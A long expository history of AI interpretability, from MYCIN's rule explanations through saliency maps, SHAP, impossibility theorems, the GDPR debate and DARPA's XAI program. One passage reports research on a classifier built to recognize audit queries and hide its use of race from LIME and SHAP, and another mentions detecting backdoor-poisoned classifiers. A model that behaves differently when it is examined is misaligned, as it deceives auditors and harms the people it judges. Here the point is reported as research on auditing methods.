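# From explainable AI to mechanistic interpretability: a history

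## Basic terms and explanation in AI before deep learning

Interpretability is research into what a trained AI model computes and why it gives the outputs it gives. It is needed because engineers choose a model's architecture, data and training procedure, but the training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

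In the 1970s, before today's language models, researchers built medical advice programs that could explain their conclusions. The explainable AI (XAI) movement, which was strongest from 2016 to 2021, aimed to give users understandable reasons for a model's decisions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, often because they worry about AI safety.

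Writers often call neural networks black boxes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply the term even to models whose every parameter is known, because a person who inspects the parameters still cannot tell what operations turn the input into the output.

### The parts of a network

A neural network might receive a photograph and output a score for "dog". Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular photograph, though the word can also mean the list of these numbers for a whole layer. A gradient is the rate at which the dog score would change if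 a given number changed slightly. Training uses the gradients of the network's error with respect to the weights, and some explanation methods use gradients with respect to the pixels.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of floppy ears. The network may represent a feature with a single neuron or with a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, 0.8 times neuron 12 plus 0.6 times neuron 40 might rise when floppy ears appear, even though neither neuron alone tracks them reliably. Some features may have no name in any human language.

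A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, applies the same small grids of weights across the whole image, so one ear detector can find ears anywhere in it. A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on text cut into words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired", a head could carry information from "dog" to "it".

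### Three distinctions

Someone who wants to understand a dog classifier can either build one that people can read or train an unreadable one and explain it afterwards. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) organizes the early history of the field around this choice. A readable model is its own explanation, whereas an explanation made afterwards is separate from the model and can be wrong about it.

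Researchers therefore distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately describe what a model computes, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Suppose the classifier has learned to respond to grass because most dogs in its training photographs stood on lawns. An explanation that points to the ears would be plausible but not faithful. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate their methods by checking whether the explanations seem intuitively plausible, instead of testing them rigorously.

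Evidence about a network's internals can be correlational or causal. If a neuron's activation rises whenever a dog is in the picture, the neuron carries information about dogs, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the activation and check whether the network's score for "dog" changes. Researchers often use correlational evidence to choose the targets for such interventions.

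### Expert systems that replayed their rules

The first programs that explained themselves needed almost no extra work to do so faithfully. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s, advised physicians on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. It made these judgments using if-then rules that experts had supplied. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how the program explained its reasoning.

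MYCIN's Rule 037 says that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, then the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN worked backwards from goals to rules. To identify an organism it needed the organism's category, and to find the category it tried Rule 037. In the published sample session it had already settled three of the rule's four conditions, so it prompted the physician to say whether the infection was hospital-acquired.

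At that point the physician could type WHY. MYCIN kept a "history tree" of every goal and the rules it had tried for that goal, and WHY moved one step up the tree. The program printed the goal it was pursuing (the category), the three conditions it had established, the one it still had to establish, and the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY moved up another step, to the goal of identifying the organism and the rule being used for it. HOW moved down the tree. When the user asked how the program had established that the organism was facultative, it cited Rule 027, and when asked about the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

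The rules used a library of only 60 primitive functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so the English text and the code that ran were two versions of the same rule. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasted this approach with "canned text", explanations that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. Programmers can change canned text and code independently, so the two may no longer agree, whereas an explanation generated from the code changes with it.

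The weakness of MYCIN's explanations became clear when William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program named GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey gives the example of the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could print this rule but not justify it. Tetracycline binds in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain these facts because it didn't need them to give correct advice. It also lacked a strategy for ordering its rules. It tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so it often asked one question before another only because of how the rules were numbered.

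Clancey also saw that an explanation can be satisfying without being accurate. Picturing bacteria eating glucose helped medical students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, even though biologists had discredited that explanation.

Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use it and ask questions aloud. When one asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain that the patient faced surgery, which can raise sensitivity to the drug. The program could report that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 when blood calcium was high, but not that calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared it to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what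 the baking powder is for. He rebuilt major portions of the program using an automatic programmer, which wrote the code from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded each step. This record served as the justification for the code, and the program gave better explanations. But the method still required someone to write down the medical facts and principles, and a program that learns its rules from examples has no author whose reasons could be recorded.

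### Readable models that learn from data

Statisticians of the 1980s had methods that learned from data and produced results people could read. A decision tree is a series of questions about one variable at a time, such as whether the patient is over 65, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The best-known algorithm, CART (1984), chooses the question that splits the cases into the purest groups, then repeats the search within each group. It measures impurity as 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of cases in class k, so a group split evenly between patients who survived and patients who died scores 0.5, and a group of only survivors scores 0. Because CART chooses each split without considering later ones, it can miss a smaller and more accurate tree.

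Generalized additive models, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986, have the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed rescaling, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that the algorithm fits to one input variable. Plotting the curve for age shows exactly what age contributes to every prediction. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

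Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician and co-inventor of CART, thought his colleagues trusted readable models too much. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures. The larger, which he estimated at 98% of statisticians, assumed that a specified process had generated the data, commonly a linear equation plus noise, and drew conclusions from the coefficients. The other treated the process as unknown and searched for any function that predicted new cases well. Breiman objected to the first approach because a coefficient describes the model's mechanism, which may not be nature's. Two statisticians can fit different equations to the same data, pass the standard checks with both, and reach incompatible conclusions about what causes what. The checks were also weak. In his simulation with seven variables, they did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely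 nonlinear.

He therefore wanted predictive accuracy on new data to come first. He held that accuracy and simplicity conflict, a claim the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later disputed. In his own consulting work, he had not always had to choose between the two. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he had built a decision tree that detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. He also argued that an accurate black box gives researchers more reliable information about the data than a simple model that fits badly.

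### The pneumonia case

Researchers had already faced this conflict in a mid-1990s hospital project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor; guessing gives 0.5). The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

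The reason was that a less accurate but readable program had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the networks, recalled in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model trained on those records predicts how asthmatics fare with intensive care. The hospital would have used the prediction to decide whom to admit, so an asthmatic sent home because of a low score would have missed the treatment that made the score low.

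The team knew ways to repair the networks, such as removing asthma from the data, but they worried about similar problems they had not found. If pregnant women had also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. Nobody had seen even the asthma rule inside the networks; the team inferred it from the simpler program. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could find and change.

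In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They used an additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of variables, which a person could read in full as 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that pools many decision trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a user could delete or redraw its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the team suspected the same cause.

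The graph accurately described the model, but it gave only correlational evidence about asthma. Physicians who knew how the hospital treated asthmatics had to explain what was wrong. The claim of equal accuracy also needs care, because the 2015 comparison included no neural network. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same patients, which would put them level with the additive model or slightly ahead. The approach also relies on each input being meaningful on its own, so a curve for blood pressure is more informative than a curve for one pixel of a photograph.

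### Looking inside networks before 2012

Researchers closer to psychology than to statistics instead studied networks that nobody had designed to be readable. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation, a way to compute gradients layer by layer, the standard training method. Bau points out that they also examined what one small network had learned when trained to tell whether a row of inputs was symmetrical. They could read a correct algorithm off its weights. Training had given mirror-image inputs weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row canceled to zero and any other row left a remainder.

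The same year, Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relation such as "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person entered the network as an arbitrary label, yet neurons in the next layer came to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family. No one had supplied those categories; the network learned them during training because they were useful for the task.

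Jeffrey Elman's 1991 network processed sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word, carrying a layer of activations, its hidden state, from each word to the next. Individual neurons were hard to interpret, so Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. He then plotted the hidden state's path along those directions as the network processed a sentence. Sentences with singular and plural subjects followed separate paths, which suggested that the network represented grammatical number. This evidence was correlational because Elman observed the paths without altering them.

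Other researchers tried to replace the network with a readable model. In the 1990s several groups converted small recurrent networks into finite automata, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, worked on any classifier. It fed the trained network as many artificial inputs as it needed, recorded the outputs and grew a decision tree to reproduce them. Craven and Shavlik scored the tree on "fidelity", the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agreed. A tree with high fidelity may still compute its outputs differently from the network, and may disagree with it on inputs unlike the test cases.

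None of these methods had been applied to anything like the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet. Its five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The pneumonia model consisted of 56 graphs labeled with medical terms, while AlexNet took in raw pixels and had about 60 million weights, most of which its own designers could not explain.

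## Saliency maps and feature attribution, 2013 to 2018

Researchers could not read AlexNet's weights, but they could try to find out which parts of a photograph had raised its score for "dog". Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, and a saliency map shows those numbers as an image. In this literature, a "feature" usually means a part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's age, rather than something the network represents internally. Davies and Khakzar note that before the rise of large pretrained models, "interpretation" and "explanation" of neural networks most often referred to these methods.

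One way to measure a contribution is to cover a patch of the photograph and see how far the score falls, as Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). This is slow because the network has to process a new image for every patch. Gradients estimate the contribution of every pixel at once.

### Gradients as pictures

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the case of a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but for small changes to one particular image I₀, a linear formula approximates its score S:

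S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The entries of w are the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels. To get them, a researcher runs the photograph through the network, picks a class, and backpropagates from that class's score to the pixels. The map shows the absolute value of each gradient. For a color image, it shows the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel. A small change to the brightest pixels would move the score most.

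The procedure takes one backward pass and needs no labels beyond those used to train the network. Simonyan and colleagues entered it in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where programs had to draw boxes around objects. A map might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so they added a step that spread the selection to similarly colored areas. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the localization task. The gradients carried information about where objects were. But localization is a poor test of faithfulness, because if a network recognizes dogs by the grass around them, a faithful map should highlight the grass and miss the dog.

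Gradient maps look speckled, and several later methods produced cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation instead changes the backward pass. Most image networks of the period used a nonlinear function called the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient if the neuron was off for this image. Guided backpropagation also blocks any gradient that is negative:

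R′ = R × [f > 0] × [R > 0]

Here R is the signal arriving from the layer above, R′ is the signal passed down, f is the neuron's activation, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The result is often a crisp outline of the object, but it is no longer the gradient of the score.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer contains many grids of activations, each recording where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in grid k to get a weight αₖ, then combines the grids Aₖ:

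map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

A grid that responds to ears gets a large weight if stronger activations in it would raise the dog score. The final ReLU removes regions that are evidence against the class. The map is coarse because these grids are much smaller than the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail by multiplying this map by the guided backpropagation map.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

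A gradient describes only how the function behaves close to the input, where it may be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance traveled:

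IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the path from 0 to 2 in the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a credit of 1. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Two networks that compute the same function get the same credits, even if their internals differ. Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well enough.

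The choice of baseline affects the attributions. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the photograph receives zero attribution, however much it affects the network's output, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or an unnatural test image. They argued that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only theirs, integrated gradients, always assigns equal attribution to interchangeable inputs. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four new sets of conditions, each of which uniquely identifies the method.

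*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any classifier because it needs only the outputs. LIME takes one input, makes many altered copies, for example by deleting random words from a text, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and presents the largest coefficients as the explanation. LIME imitates the classifier only near one input, whereas TREPAN had imitated a whole network with a decision tree. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 92.4% accuracy. LIME's explanations revealed that the classifier relied on quirks of the dataset that would not help it with other texts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's procedure introduces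 several sources of uncertainty into its explanations.

Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. SHAP treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. Inputs not yet added take values from a background dataset, often the training data.

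Suppose a model has two inputs that can each be off (0) or on (1), and its outputs are f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 2, f(0,1) = 0 and f(1,1) = 6. The background has both inputs off. Turning on input 1 first adds 2, and then turning on input 2 adds 4. Turning on input 2 first adds 0, and then turning on input 1 adds 6. Each input's credit is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is (2 + 6)/2 = 4 for input 1 and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for input 2.

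Lundberg and Lee proved that within a family of methods that includes LIME, only one way of assigning credit to inputs has three properties. The credits add up to the output, absent inputs get no credit, and an input's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since even ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose version of SHAP therefore uses approximations that assume the inputs are independent.

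Two principled rules can still disagree about how to divide credit among inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number along the whole path from baseline to input. The Shapley rule gives x₁ and x₂ half each. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seemed somewhat subjective.

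Attribution spread because people could apply it to networks they already had. Caruana's team had to choose a readable model in advance, whereas a saliency map required no change to the network, did not reduce its accuracy and gave the user a picture immediately. Researchers also used attribution to find faults in networks. Integrated gradients showed that one question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method assigned identical credit to atoms bonded to different neighbors, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the network's architecture.

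### Randomized weights and labels

Researchers often chose among saliency methods by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that did not depend on appearance. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output back toward the input. This took 17 stages in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. By the end the network could no longer recognize anything, so a map that explained its earlier decision should have changed.

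When Adebayo and colleagues randomized parts of a trained network, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely did, however much of the network they randomized. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one cannot depend on what the network learned, so it is useless for finding mistakes in what the network learned. The team compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. An outline of a bird looks like a reason for the label "bird", so people may accept it as an explanation.

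With integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after many stages, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class broke down almost immediately. The method multiplies a gradient term by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random. Grad-CAM's success depends partly on the measure. On structural similarity, one of the team's measures, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those from guided backpropagation.

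For the label test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for one such network's answer. Integrated gradients also preserved the digit's shape, and the team thought an analyst might mistake its map for a legitimate explanation. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those for a network trained on the correct labels.

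A method can pass both tests and still assign importance wrongly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the tests as a minimum that even a naive method should meet. The tests are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied the weight test to maps from a new image model.

### Further ways to make attribution fail

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it, so the new network gave the same outputs for the shifted images as the old one gave for the originals. The explanations should therefore stay the same too. In a model that computes wx, the gradient is w before and after a shift of c, but a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives wx before and w(x + c) after, so its explanation changes. Barez and colleagues still list this among the reliability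 problems of attribution.

Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou (2017) altered the images instead, and found that changes too small for a person to notice could produce a very different saliency map while leaving the predicted label the same. This makes maps easy to manipulate, although the method may not always be at fault. If the network's gradients differ sharply between two nearly identical images, a faithful gradient map has to differ too.

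An older check on a saliency map was to delete the pixels it ranked highest and see whether the network's score fell. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected that the score might fall only because the network had never seen such damaged images. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) addressed this with remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left (described in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*, 2020). If those pixels were important, accuracy should drop steeply. Hooker's team found that for plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, it dropped no more than when they removed pixels at random.

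A small drop in accuracy under ROAR doesn't prove that the map misdescribed the original network, because the new classifier can learn to use clues that the old one ignored. If a dog's head is missing, for example, it may learn to use the tail. The 2020 paper reported that two techniques that learn what to mask in an image passed both ROAR and the weight test.

Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can be built to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods query a model with artificial inputs, which often look unlike real data. Slack's team trained a detector to recognize these inputs and built it into a classifier. The classifier used race to make decisions about real people, but switched to a harmless feature when the detector flagged an input as artificial. LIME and SHAP often ranked the harmless feature as most important, so an auditor who relied on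 either method could have approved a model that based its decisions about real people on race.

### The impossibility theorems

Even without deception, credits can leave out what a user wants to know. The table shows three models with the same Shapley credits for the input (1,1). Model A is the earlier example.

| Model | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Credits for inputs 1 and 2 | Effect of switching off input 2 |
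|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 and 2 | output falls by 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 and 2 | output falls by 2 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 and 2 | no change |

Someone who sees only the credits cannot tell whether switching off input 2 would matter a great deal or not at all.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). It covers every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own function.

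Suppose a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one model of each kind with exactly the same credit for income. To construct them, they fixed the model's behavior near the applicant and bent the function elsewhere. This changes the comparison with the baseline, and therefore the credit, while the behavior near the applicant stays the same. Any test that uses only the credits then satisfies

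specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behavior when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when the model does not. Each is calculated for the model where it is lowest. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and no method the theorem covers can offer a better guarantee. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. Bilodeau and colleagues pointed to a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results, a conclusion that does not follow from the values alone.

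A worst-case theorem does not rule out better results on networks trained on real data, so the team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the effects of varying the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image experiments scored individual pixels, so they are weaker evidence of whether a map can highlight the right region.

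SHAP uses a consistent rule to divide the difference between this output and a typical one among the input features. A defender could argue that it was never meant to predict the effect of changing a feature. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but accepting it means giving up many of the uses that made the method attractive, such as telling the loan applicant what to change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) raises a different problem, caused by correlated inputs. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one, as Breiman's two statisticians could fit different equations to the same data. Full rankings of the inputs that are faithful to each model will then differ, so they cannot also remain stable when someone retrains the model.

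### Where attribution still works

Bilodeau and colleagues also identified cases in which attribution works. Most methods recover a linear model's behavior exactly. For any smooth model, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. For larger changes, they recommended defining the question precisely and querying the model many times. For example, if there is a known limit on how fast a model's output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect reliance on ten pixels of an X-ray watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method can't replace a saliency map of a whole photograph.

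Attribution therefore remains useful for generating hypotheses to test, because it takes little compute. A researcher who suspects that the word "charles" triggers a yes/no classification can replace the name and run the model again. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but consider it insufficient on its own when a safety decision requires an explanation of the model's internal computation.

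Mechanistic interpretability researchers now apply the same calculation to activations inside the network. In a technique called attribution patching, they multiply the gradient of the output with respect to a component's activation by a proposed change in that activation to estimate the change's effect. This lets them screen thousands of components in a few runs, then intervene directly on the most promising ones. The interventions catch false positives among the top-ranked components, but researchers may never test a component that ranks low because the function is flat at that point and its gradient is close to zero, as in the example at x = 2.

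## The explainable-AI movement and DARPA's program, 2016 to 2021

Computer scientists were working on attribution methods when journalists, defendants and lawmakers began to demand explanations for decisions that software made about people. The best-known case was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In May 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did in the two years after they were scored. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

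Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides had a point, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both and also make each kind of error equally often in both.

These statistics did not show how COMPAS calculated a score, and Northpointe kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen his COMPAS score, and Loomis argued that the secrecy denied him due process. The state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016 but required warnings to judges about the score's limits.

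Publishing the formula would have helped Loomis, but it would not have been enough if COMPAS had been a neural network. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, drew on Jenna Burrell's account of three barriers to transparency. Disclosure removes the first, which is that a company may conceal its algorithm. It does not change the fact that most people cannot read code, or that the mathematics of machine learning does not match the way people reason.

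### The dispute over the GDPR

Goodman and Flaxman argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, would create a "right to explanation". Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the company must usually let the person contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Articles 13 and 14 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

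They held that an adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out whether belonging to a minority made an applicant less likely to get a loan. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that one cannot reliably answer that kind of question from Shapley credits alone.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that the GDPR contains no such right. They argued that its binding articles require at most a general account of how a system works, which a company can give before it makes any decision. A right to an explanation of a particular decision after it is made, such as why one person was rejected, appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not legally binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting this right in the articles, but the final version did not include it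 there.

Edwards and Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), also doubted that the GDPR's text firmly established a right to explanation. They read Article 22 mainly as a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision. The claim still spread, and the *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019) cited Goodman and Flaxman's version of it as a reason explainable AI mattered.

The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15, which covers access to personal data, entitles people in that position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed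 the result.

### DARPA's program

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had a different user in mind, a soldier or intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to rely on a machine. In the briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told bidders that DARPA expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. It chose 11, plus a team to study the psychology of explanation, and the four-year program began in May 2017. At the planned rates, the 11 teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over the four years. Daigle (2017) reported in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* that one of them, led by Charles River Analytics, received a contract worth close to $8 million.

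The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a system picked out events of interest in images, video and text, and an analyst decided which to pursue. In autonomy, a simulated drone or other agent learned by trial and error, and an operator decided which missions to give it. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that five teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

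DARPA backed three technical strategies. Teams could modify deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, train models with a readable structure, or infer an approximate explanation from a black box's behavior, as LIME does. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could list both as reasons for labeling an object a bicycle. Charles River's team added concepts to the input or removed them, and built a causal model of the effects. A Rutgers team explained a decision by showing the training examples most likely to teach a user how the model worked.

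The psychology team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, modeled explanation as a sequence in which a user receives an explanation and then forms a mental model of the system (beliefs about how it works and when it fails). A better mental model should help the user perform the task and judge when to trust the system. Each step had corresponding measures, including satisfaction ratings, tests of whether users could predict the system's behavior, and scores on the task itself. In 2016 DARPA had asked for a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work, but the schedule Gunning and Aha published in 2019 listed a theoretical model instead.

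To evaluate the systems, the Naval Research Laboratory and the psychology team prepared a framework with four conditions. Users worked with the explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, or with a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing the explainable system with the standard one shows whether the developers gave up accuracy to get them. However, the framework had no direct measure of faithfulness. The closest substitute was whether users could predict the system's behavior in new situations, which even an unfaithful explanation can help them do.

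Turek presented several practical results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021, as the program ended, including two tools that help developers debug models. Berkeley's "guided zoom" compared the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it had relied on in training, and used the comparison to correct mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. A tool from Carnegie Mellon helped people identify classifiers that an attacker had poisoned with a hidden trigger, and a person using it did better than the automated systems of September 2020.

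Explaining a system to the people who depend on it proved harder. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues of the Charles River team concluded that many agents trained by trial and error performed well but were so brittle that they were hard to explain. The researchers also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" mental models of AI systems and often kept them.

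### Disagreement over what to ask for

Zachary Lipton had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers used "interpretability" for several different goals. Some wanted a model simple enough to work through by hand, a model whose every part has a meaning, or a training procedure with guarantees, while others wanted only a helpful explanation after the fact. A method that achieves one of these goals may not achieve another. Lipton also questioned the usual ranking of models, because a linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs can be harder to follow than a small network. He warned that developers who optimize explanations to satisfy people may produce ones that are plausible but misleading.
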